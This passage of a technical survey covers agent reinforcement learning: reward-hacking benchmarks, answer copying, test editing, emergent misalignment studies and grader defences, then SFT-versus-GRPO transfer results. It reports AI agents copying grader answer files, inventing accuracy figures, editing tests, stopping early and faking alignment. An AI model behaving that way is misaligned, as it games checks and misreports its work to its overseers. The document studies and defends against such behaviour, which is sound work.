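The copying came to light because one test case mistakenly required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop in a contract's preamble as a fatal violation. No honest review would do that, so an agent that passed the case must have seen the answer. Wahi now plants such "canary" cases on purpose. In a set of 47 cases with one canary, an honest agent can score at most 97.9%, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. In reinforcement learning, canary results should be logged but left out of the reward, or training would reinforce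 the copying they detect.

Copying also happens during training. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding agents that recovered the published fix from a project's version history or copied the missing code from another folder. *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists 60 cases in which the environment revealed the reference answer through feedback, error messages or metadata, and 14 in which an agent could recover the solution from files or online sources.

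Removing the reference answer prevents copying, but models may still look for it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects, after removing later versions of the code and blocking the network. Nearly every model still looked for the stored fix on some tasks, mostly the hardest ones, though Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Gui interprets the attempts as a shortcut that the models learned in training environments where the answer was available. This is plausible, since the test contained no fix to find, but the study did not observe the models' training.

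### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often agents take such shortcuts when an honest solution exists. The tasks involve processing data, analysing server logs, making programs faster and rebuilding damaged records. Each of the four families has six steps, which an agent attempts separately or in chains of up to seven. A program outside the agent's sandbox recomputes the correct result, and separate rules search the logs for exploits, so a rollout can count as both correct and exploitative.

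In one log-analysis task, OpenAI's o3 found a grader's file with the precomputed answers and copied them. This took two tool calls, while an honest solution takes about eight. The answers were right, so the rollout would have received an outcome reward. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. Instead, it invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file. The submission passed because the checker tested only whether the required fields and file were present.

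The table shows eight of the 13 models. On the hard versions, the same shortcuts are available but the honest solution takes more work.

| Model | Task success (%) | Exploits, standard tasks (%) | Exploits, hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
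| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

Every model used exploits more often on the hard version, although the increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable individually. Rates also rose sharply in chains of five tasks. The fifth task is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer confirm its own work. Low exploit rates on easy tasks therefore don't reliably predict behaviour on difficult ones.

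DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pre-training, offer the closest comparison of models with and without heavy reinforcement learning. V3's later training relied mainly on SFT, while R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. R1-Zero exploited far more often in all four task families, but the difference could come from adding reinforcement learning, leaving out V3's other training, or both. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate in the table and no detected exploits on standard tasks, so strong performance doesn't depend on taking shortcuts.

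Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit by randomising intermediate results, checking each step, protecting the grader and restricting file access. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). Protecting the grader and restricting file access had the largest individual effects, cutting exploits by 41.5% and 36.9%. These are reductions in detected exploits, and the detection rules may miss new ones.

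Reading the agent's reasoning helps detect exploits, but it misses some. In 72% of exploits by models that showed their reasoning, the model openly justified the shortcut, often as a way to save time; the rest contained no such explanation. In a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, according to an August investigation by METR, an independent evaluator.

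### How a small share of cheating examples spreads

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment to study where this cheating comes from. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example making 24 from 3, 4 and 2. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can change both. The training reward is 1 if the test passes. A hidden check against the original problem shows whether the model solved it, so the model has cheated in any rollout that passes the test but fails the hidden check.

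Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. They then gave the models that had not learned to cheat supervised fine-tuning on 15,599 solutions from o4-mini, a stronger model. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, which is common practice, but about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, however, most had begun to exploit the test, and the 7B Qwen2.5 model ended up cheating in 96.3% of its attempts.

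Fewer than 200 bad examples were enough because GRPO can reinforce a behaviour that succeeds only occasionally. SFT made cheating just likely enough to appear in some groups, and cheating earned the reward more reliably than arithmetic did. However, Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, and the cheating rate stayed below 20% in two smaller models. In another test with 2,000 examples, cheating started earlier when a larger share of the examples showed it.

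The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues showed the models a few tests for each problem and hid the rest. A judge looked for solutions that just stored the answers to the visible tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share that did this rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for the general 7B model. Storing answers is different from changing the test file, so the models had learned more than one specific exploit. The exact rates are uncertain because the judge's labels agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels.

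Removing the cheating examples before SFT worked best. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other remedy. Deducting part of the reward when cheating was detected also worked, and the model kept improving at the real task. Instructions not to change the tests reduced cheating too, but success on the real task fell to zero with the stricter wording and stayed near 40% with the milder one.

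A partial deduction for cheating can fail under GRPO. If four rollouts in a group of eight cheat and the others fail, a 75% deduction leaves the cheats with a reward of 0.25 and an advantage of +1, the same as with no deduction. If one of the four had solved the task honestly instead, the other three would have an advantage of only +0.10. Partial deductions are therefore weakest on the hard tasks where cheating is most common, and it is safer to give detected cheats no reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* also compared penalties with other remedies on a 4B model. Its best methods performed about as well as training in an environment that the model couldn't exploit.

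### Does cheating lead to wider misbehaviour?

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models documents about possible exploits, then trained them in coding environments used for Anthropic's own products. Models that learned to cheat on coding tests also pretended to share their trainers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. Preventing the cheating, varied safety training and inoculation prompting each stopped this behaviour. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable in this setting.

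Results from later studies are mixed. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, using prompts that hinted at the exploits. As the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more in unrelated scenarios, for example by framing a colleague. Misbehaviour did not increase in runs where the model never learned to cheat. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated, but its misbehaviour in these scenarios stayed near the level of honest models.

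Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tested other open models at the UK AI Security Institute and found only some of the wider misbehaviour. They measured no benefit from inoculation prompting, but low misbehaviour rates and wide error bars make that result hard to interpret. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports cheating without severe misbehaviour in models that received only reinforcement learning.

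The disagreement may arise because the starting models differ in how strongly they associate cheating with bad conduct. Jose and Stastny tried to weaken that association before reinforcement learning by training the model on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as useful and acceptable. The model agreed with this view when asked, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's stated view of cheating is therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will affect its other behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) adds that common remedies can leave misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts.

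In these experiments, models deliberately exploited coding tests, so they don't show that an agent that ignores its search results will go on to deceive people. The possibility of wider effects is still a good reason to remove known exploits before training rather than rely on correcting the model afterwards.

### Keeping the answer and the grader out of reach

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes defences used in a training campaign of more than 100 million rollouts. For coding tasks, the team removed later project history and leftover files that could reveal the solution. They also graded each submission in a separate environment, so changes the agent made to its own environment couldn't affect the tests. In their early terminal tasks, the agent and the grader had shared an environment, which proved too easy to exploit.

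The team tested terminal tasks before using them. A stored solution had to earn full reward in all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to earn zero in all five. They then gave another agent a list of known exploits and told it to earn the reward with a wrong or incomplete solution. They discarded any task where it succeeded. This test goes further than the scripted agents in the previous section, because an adversarial agent can find weaknesses the designer didn't think of.

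For web search, the team dropped questions that a model could answer without searching and blocked pages that contained both the question and its answer. This removes some of the incentive to search without using the results. A designer can check for questions that don't require tools by switching the tools off. If the policy still answers, say, 30% of the training questions correctly, those questions give it little reason to use what the tools return.

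Strict defences can also interfere with legitimate work. *Avalon-M1* lists 23 cases in which protections blocked legitimate actions or hid results that the agent needed. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes returning an explanation when a call is blocked, so that the agent can continue another way. Ending the rollout with a score of zero would instead penalise everything the agent had done up to that point, including any legitimate steps.

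### Checking the work as well as the answer

An outcome check alone can't distinguish a copied answer from one the agent worked out. A process check can, but it may reject unusual but legitimate solutions, and the agent may learn to satisfy it without doing the work, as with any judge or rubric. It therefore makes sense to keep the outcome reward and use process checks mainly on rollouts that pass the outcome check. This also saves computation, because failed rollouts get no outcome reward anyway.

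In Beam's coding tasks, a judge reads the submissions that pass the tests and gives zero reward to those it classifies as successful hacks. The judge needs a low rate of false alarms, because most passing submissions should be honest. Suppose 2% of them are hacks, and the judge catches 90% of the hacks but also flags 5% of the honest submissions. About 73% of the flagged submissions would then be honest, so giving them all zero reward would penalise more honest submissions than hacks. The designer could have a second judge check each flagged submission, or leave uncertain ones out of the update.

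File access logs can support the judge's verdict. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants solution and test files in the environment and records every attempt to read or change them. In training, a decoy file should contain a wrong answer, so that copying it fails the outcome check. But access alone doesn't prove cheating. Of the 50 flagged rollouts Thaman checked by hand, three were borderline cases where the agent had listed a folder but hadn't used what it found.

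When an agent's task is to look something up, a designer can often use the final answer to check whether it did so, by varying what the tool returns. The simulated weather tool could return 18 °C for Paris in one rollout and 11 °C in another, with the reference answer changing to match. An agent that answered from memory or from an old results file would then usually be wrong, but any agent that read the reply would be right, whichever tool it used. The altered values should stay plausible, because an agent would be right to question a reply of 60 °C.

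## Testing whether the skill carries over to new tools and tasks

An agent that does its training tasks honestly can still fail when the tools or requests change. Companies rename functions and replace services, and users ask for things that no tool can do. A benchmark score often combines results from several of these changes, so it helps to separate them. The table shows how each change might look for an agent trained on weather requests.

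| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool names | `get_weather` becomes `Tool_a2fb`, with the same description |
| The tools | The agent gets a tide-table tool that was not in its training data |
| The dataset | A different pipeline wrote the requests and references |
| Task length | Training tasks need one or two calls, but test tasks need six |
| The format | A call uses the key `args` instead of `arguments` |
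| Whether any tool fits | The user wants a restaurant, but the agent has only weather tools |

A model that handles one kind of change may still fail on another. After SFT, Hao and colleagues' model kept about three-quarters of its accuracy on new tools but scored 0% when the call format also changed. The model trained with TIER gained far less on BFCL than on TIER's own benchmark.

### The early case for reinforcement learning

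Qian and colleagues compared GRPO, using ToolRL's partial-credit reward, with SFT on the same 4,000 examples. They also tried a short round of SFT on 400 examples before GRPO. These are the overall scores on BFCL version 3, in per cent:

| Model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | Short SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.41 | 40.67 | 46.20 | 40.93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.04 | 41.97 | 52.98 | 46.42 |
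| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.97 | 36.53 | 58.38 | 39.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.09 | 44.16 | 44.10 | 42.54 |

GRPO's lead over SFT is largest on the 7B model, but SFT made that model worse than it was before training. The same thing happened on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require web searches and are scored only on the final answer. The 7B model scored 69.6% before training, 30.4% after SFT and 72.0% after GRPO. The GRPO-trained model beat the SFT-trained one by more than 40 points but answered only three more questions correctly than the original model, so GRPO's lead at this size mostly reflects the damage SFT did.

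SFT before reinforcement learning also hurt transfer, lowering the final scores of all four models on BFCL, Bamboogle and API-Bank. Yet the 3B model earned more reward during training with prior SFT than without it. Qian and colleagues suggest that SFT led the models to memorise patterns in data that closely resembled the reinforcement learning tasks. A higher training reward can therefore reflect familiarity with the training data, so it's a poor way to choose between models.

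The harm from prior SFT may be specific to GRPO. When Qian and colleagues used PPO with the same reward, prior SFT raised the API-Bank scores of all four models, in one case from 40.54% to 57.12%. Their BFCL table appears to contain a copying error, because the 3B and 7B models have identical results in six of seven columns after the short round of SFT.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for reinforcement learning when they trained a model on 5,518 ToolACE examples. The model averaged 83.24% on BFCL's single-turn calls after reinforcement learning with Tool-N1's exact-match reward, 82.71% after SFT on reasoning from a stronger model, and 81.47% after SFT on the calls alone. Using half the examples for SFT and half for reinforcement learning gave 83.17%.

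A gap of half a point from one run per method is too small to show which method is better. Reinforcement learning on half the examples scored 83.01%, slightly more than SFT on all of them, which may be the more interesting result. Zhang, Dong and colleagues also report that their model scored more than six points higher than an existing model that its developers had fine-tuned on xLAM data. But their model has 7 billion parameters and the other has 8 billion, so the two were trained from different base models.

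### A controlled comparison across six model sizes

The broadest comparison so far is the September 2026 study by Laskar and colleagues. They trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on xLAM-60k, ToolACE, Glaive (a set of conversations with occasional function calls) and a mixture of the three. For each model and dataset, they compared SFT, GRPO, and SFT on half the data followed by GRPO on the other half. Before separating training and test examples, they removed near-duplicates, which eliminated more than half of Glaive.

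The reward for GRPO gives partial credit for agreement with a reference call:

$$R = \max\big(0,\ 0.2f + 0.3n + 0.5a - 0.1e\big)$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the output parses, $n$ is the share of reference calls with a matching tool name, $a$ is the score for arguments, and $e$ is the number of extra calls. The reward is 0 if the output doesn't parse. When the reference contains no call, the reward is 1 if the model makes no call and 0 otherwise. Of the four Paris rollouts, the reference call scores 1 and the call with the missing unit scores 0.75. The correct answer from `forecast` scores 0.2, the same as the irrelevant news search.

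When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, SFT was best in 15 of 18 tests, GRPO in two and the combination in one. All three exceptions were on Glaive. In the 54 transfer tests, GRPO was best in 29, SFT in 19 and the combination in six, but GRPO's average lead over SFT was less than one point.

That average hides large differences in opposite directions. Also, 18 of the 54 tests involve models trained on the mixture, which includes the dataset used for testing. In the other 36, GRPO was the sole winner 25 times and led SFT by 1.4 points on average. The gap depended heavily on the training data:

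| Training data | Tests | GRPO minus SFT, average (points) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaive | 12 | +8.2 | −1.2 to +29.3 |
| xLAM-60k | 12 | +2.2 | 0 to +4.4 |
| ToolACE | 12 | −6.1 | −34.1 to +3.3 |
| Mixture | 18 | −0.5 | −3.9 to +1.5 |

GRPO's large gains over SFT when training on Glaive came mainly from small models. SFT on Glaive lowered the 1.7B model's accuracy on xLAM from 68.1% to 43.5%, while GRPO raised it to 72.8%. GRPO's lead on this test shrank as models grew, and SFT was slightly ahead at 32B. Small models seem to lose more of their existing ability when they are trained to imitate narrow data.

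The losses after GRPO on ToolACE are harder to explain. Accuracy on xLAM was 41.4% for the 4B model, 77.3% for the 8B model and 57.0% for the 32B model. More than half of ToolACE's examples require no call, whereas every xLAM example requires one, so some models may have learned to decline to make calls too often. But Glaive has an even larger share of examples without calls, and GRPO on Glaive did not cause a similar loss. Each setting has only one score, so an unstable training run is just as plausible an explanation.

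The comparison between SFT and GRPO also depends on the type of SFT. Laskar and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed. At the 4B model size, they also tried full SFT, which trains all the weights. When trained and tested on the same dataset, full SFT scored 80.4% on xLAM, 22.8% on ToolACE and 44.1% on Glaive. GRPO scored higher on all three (83.3%, 25.5% and 46.1%), and SFT with LoRA scored higher still. With full SFT as the only baseline, GRPO would have looked better even on the training dataset.

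Laskar and colleagues say that the choice of dataset changed accuracy by up to 55 points. That figure compares models that were each tested on their own training dataset, so it partly reflects differences in test difficulty. On any single test set, changing the training data moved accuracy by at most about 45 points, which is still a large effect. The mixture was the safest choice because it stayed within one to five points of the best specialised model on each test set.

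All these scores measure exact agreement with a reference call. A model that answers the Paris request with `forecast` fails both the training check and the test. SFT trains a model to reproduce the reference, so this measure may favour SFT, and nobody knows how the ranking would change if the tests checked outcomes. The best model matched only 33.1% of the ToolACE references, but some of its other answers could be valid alternatives.

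### Changing the names, descriptions and replies

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested one change at a time and scored the final answer. They built 12 simulated tools for looking up places, phone numbers and ticket prices. The places have random names, so a model can't answer from memory. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with SFT on all its weights and another with GRPO, using 6,050 tasks for training and 880 for testing. The GRPO reward was 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for the right format, with no credit for matching reference calls.

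The tests have four levels:

- Perception covers reworded requests, a changed call format, and new tool names or descriptions.
- Interaction covers unfamiliar reply formats, errors, empty replies, and replies that tell the agent to use another tool.
- Reasoning covers changed rules, shortcuts that replace two calls with one, and tools whose inputs and outputs have been swapped.
- Internalisation covers impossible tasks and a new subject, medical registration, with the same underlying structure.

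Lv and colleagues changed tool names in three ways. They added a small word (`search_for_map_coordinates`), used synonyms, or replaced the whole name with a random label (`Tool_r6t7`). In a harder test, they kept a tool's name but changed its description to rule out its former use, and moved that use to a tool with a different name. For example, `get_adult_cost_by_name` now calculated only a service fee, while `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` gave the ticket price.

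The table shows accuracy and error rates at the end of training. The name and description results are averages over three tools. The error rate is the share of invalid calls, except in the row for changed descriptions, where it measures calls to the old tool.

| Test | Accuracy, SFT (%) | Accuracy, GRPO (%) | Errors, SFT (%) | Errors, GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 82.3 | 91.4 | – | – |
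| Small word added to name | 76.7 | 90.6 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Synonyms | 78.5 | 90.3 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Random names | 65.2 | 86.0 | 7.3 | 5.4 |
| Old name, changed description | 49.8 | 68.7 | 17.7 | 3.8 |
| New subject | 59.2 | 87.8 | 16.1 | 7.5 |

The GRPO model handled every change in the table better than the SFT model did. The SFT model was more sensitive to some names than the averages show. When Lv and colleagues inserted a "1" into the name of the adult-price tool, the SFT model's error rate rose from about 0.5% to 17.3%. The GRPO model's rate stayed at about 10%, so the new name did not cause its errors on that tool.

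The GRPO model did worse than the SFT model when irrelevant chat surrounded the request. Its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 61.0%, while the SFT model's fell from 82.3% to 75.2%. Swapping the tools' inputs and outputs cut both models' accuracy by more than half. For example, a tool that found a name from a phone number would now find a phone number from a name. Both models often acted as if the tools had not changed.

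GRPO's advantage was clearest when a tool's reply named a replacement tool. The GRPO model averaged 89.1% and the SFT model 57.3%. In one example, the SFT model was told that a setting had changed to 3, invented a meaning for it and looked up an unrelated phone number. The GRPO model repeated its call with the new setting.

This difference could arise because the SFT examples showed only calls that worked, while the GRPO model made its own mistakes and saw the resulting errors. When Lv and colleagues altered 30% of the SFT examples to include new names, failed calls and impossible tasks, the relative loss of accuracy in the changed-description test fell from 50.4% to 4.1%. More varied SFT data may therefore provide much of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning.

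### Requests that no tool can meet

Training only on solvable tasks doesn't teach an agent when to stop. In one of Lv and colleagues' tests, a necessary tool failed and there was no substitute. Only 0.2% of the SFT model's responses admitted that it couldn't do the task, compared with 12.2% for the untrained model. The GRPO model also rarely refused, though it often acknowledged the error before making up an answer. A reward for correct answers gives an admission of failure no more credit than a wrong guess.

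*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests two other situations, where the agent has either no tools or only an irrelevant one. GRPO increased made-up tool use in both, even when the training data was school mathematics with no tools. A designer therefore can't assume that the problem comes only from tool-use data.

ToolRL's results are more mixed. After GRPO, the rate of correct refusals on BFCL rose from 56.0% to 84.9% for the 3B Qwen model and from 62.7% to 76.7% for the 7B model. It fell from 82.5% to 56.4% for the 1.5B model, but that model may have refused so often before training because it could barely make a valid call.

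Researchers also disagree about how easily training can fix the problem. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), instructions in the prompt barely helped in the two no-tool tests, and training on pairs of good and bad answers reduced made-up tool use but also made the agents less useful. But Lv and colleagues raised refusals from 0.2% to 99.6% by adding impossible tasks to the SFT data. In their test, the agent gets an explicit error message, which is easier to recognise than a tool that looks relevant but isn't.

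A high refusal rate can also mean that the agent refuses too readily. Each impossible request should therefore have a nearly identical one that the agent can meet. For example, the agent could get the same restaurant request once with only weather tools and once with a restaurant search added.

### When training scores rise and transfer falls

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, studied agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Their August 2026 experiments used two rewards based on automatic tests of the finished work. The binary reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The partial reward is

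$$R = 0.5 \times \text{share of tests passed} + 0.5 \times \mathbb{1}[\text{all tests passed}]$$

Neither reward compares the agent's commands with a reference, so it can choose its own route.

Qwen3-8B was first trained with supervised fine-tuning on about 13,600 trajectories from a narrow set of sources. Reinforcement learning with the partial reward then raised both the training reward and the score on similar held-out tasks, but performance on outside benchmarks fell. The agent had learned to pass some of the tests and then declare the task finished.

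GRPO can encourage agents to stop early when no attempt passes every test. Suppose a task has ten tests. Half the rollouts stop after passing eight and earn 0.4, while the other half keep working, break something and pass only six, earning 0.3. The rollouts that stopped early get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, although none completed the task.

Starting from SFT on a more varied set of 78,000 trajectories changed the result, and outside scores improved with both the binary and the partial reward. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model with broader skills can solve more of the training tasks and needs shortcuts less. But the varied set was also almost six times as large, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The training tasks also had unreliable tests, which made shortcuts easier.

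Another experiment by Yao and colleagues does control for the number of trajectories, using a random sample of 13,600 from the varied set. They also ran reinforcement learning on a cleaner collection of tasks. The narrow and varied versions performed about equally after SFT, but the varied version was much better after reinforcement learning. A designer who checks transfer only after SFT could therefore choose the wrong starting model.

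Variety in the reinforcement learning tasks mattered less. Yao and colleagues divided the cleaner tasks into eight subjects. The model solved 32.3% of about 300 held-out tasks after SFT, 53.9% after reinforcement learning on all eight subjects and 49.2% after reinforcement learning on only two, debugging and systems. Training on those two subjects also raised success on data-processing tasks from 29.2% to 47.7%. However, the held-out tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks, so this shows transfer between subjects but not to a different kind of environment.

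Yao and colleagues think that reinforcement learning teaches general habits, such as checking results and abandoning a failed approach, while earlier training supplies the specific skills. In their tests, the habits an agent showed in a trajectory predicted success better than the skills it used, though this doesn't prove that the habits caused the success. When they rewarded the agent for checking its work, it checked more often but did not score higher overall. Penalising repeated commands did raise its score.

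### Algorithm, reward or data?

Each of these studies changed more than one thing. For each study, the table lists the reward, the test, and one difference that makes the result harder to interpret.

| Study | Reward for reinforcement learning | Main test score | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Partial credit for matching calls | Mostly matching calls | SFT damaged the 7B model |
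| Zhang, Dong and colleagues | Exact match | Matching calls | The gap is only half a point |
| Laskar and colleagues | Partial credit for matching calls | Exact match | GRPO used much more computation |
| Lv and colleagues | Correct answer and format | Correct answer | SFT data contained no failed calls |
| Yao and colleagues | Binary or partial test results | Test results | The varied SFT data was also larger |

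GRPO had a large advantage when Lv and colleagues rewarded correct answers, but almost none on average when Laskar and colleagues rewarded agreement with a reference. Perhaps outcome rewards teach skills that transfer, while matching rewards mostly teach a model to copy. But the studies also used different models, datasets, types of SFT and test metrics, any of which could explain the disagreement.

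The evidence that data matters is stronger. Laskar and colleagues held the algorithm and reward fixed and still saw very large changes when they switched datasets. Lv and colleagues removed most of one large SFT failure by changing only the training examples. No study in the table compares an outcome reward with a matching reward on unseen tools, so the evidence about the reward is not as clean.

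### A test that isolates the reward

To find out whether a matching reward harms transfer, a designer should train the same model on the same tasks and change only the program that scores its rollouts. Dariani and colleagues offer a useful starting point. In one chemistry environment, they defined separate rewards for tool names, for names with arguments and for the final answer, plus an equal mix:

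$$R_{\text{mix}} = 0.5\,R_{\text{tool}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

Their answer reward only looks for the tools' results in the reply, so a test of transfer would need a real outcome check instead.

The full test could work as follows:

1. Build simulated tools that the program can reset. Give each task a working reference trajectory and a separate check of the final answer or state. About half the tasks should have at least two good solutions that use different tools.
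2. Reserve some tools for testing. Remove near-duplicates under other names, or the test may measure memory.
3. Give one model a short round of SFT, so that it knows the call format and sometimes succeeds. Every run then starts from this model.
4. Train separate copies with exact match, ToolRL's partial credit, an outcome reward and an equal mix of partial credit and outcome. Rescale the two parts of the mix to the same range first.
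5. Use the same tasks, number of rollouts and number of updates for each copy. Try the same set of learning rates for every reward, and repeat each run at least three times.
6. Choose checkpoints with held-out tasks that use the training tools, so that the test tools don't influence the choice.
7. Score every final model by outcome on the reserved tools, and record its agreement with the references separately.

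All the copies of the model should train on whole tasks with working tools, even when the reward depends only on the calls. If the copy with the matching reward trained on single recorded steps while the copy with the outcome reward trained on whole tasks, a difference in their results could come from either the reward or the type of training task. Running the tools for every copy also keeps the amount of computation similar. An SFT baseline is useful but needs its own compute budget, because it requires much less computation per example.

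The most informative comparison is between tasks with one good solution and tasks with several. Suppose the outcome reward beats exact match by 8 points on tasks with several solutions but by only 1 point on tasks with one. That would support the idea that exact match hurts performance by penalising alternative solutions. If the gap were 8 points on both, something else would have to explain it, such as how often each reward provided a signal.

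A second check is to disable the tool that the reference uses. On the Paris request, `get_weather` would return an error while `forecast` still worked. A policy that had kept both methods could switch to `forecast`. The designer should also run this check on the starting model, because training can't have removed a method that the model never had.

The other kinds of transfer need separate tests with the same models. These would use random names, changed descriptions, a second call format, tasks longer than any in training, and pairs of possible and impossible requests. A single test combining all these changes wouldn't show which one caused a failure.

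The test set has to be large enough to detect the expected effect. With 1,000 tasks and success rates near 60%, chance alone can produce a difference of about 4 points between two equally good models. With 5,000 tasks, this falls to about 2 points. Testing every model on the same tasks reduces it somewhat. More tasks can't replace repeated training runs, though, because results can vary much more from one run to another.

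The designer should also compare how many tool calls each model makes, because success rates don't measure this. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), training with an outcome-only reward raised a 7B model's tool use from 2.2 to 6.8 turns per task. If the model trained with the outcome reward scores two points higher but makes three times as many calls, a company that pays for each call may still prefer the other model.
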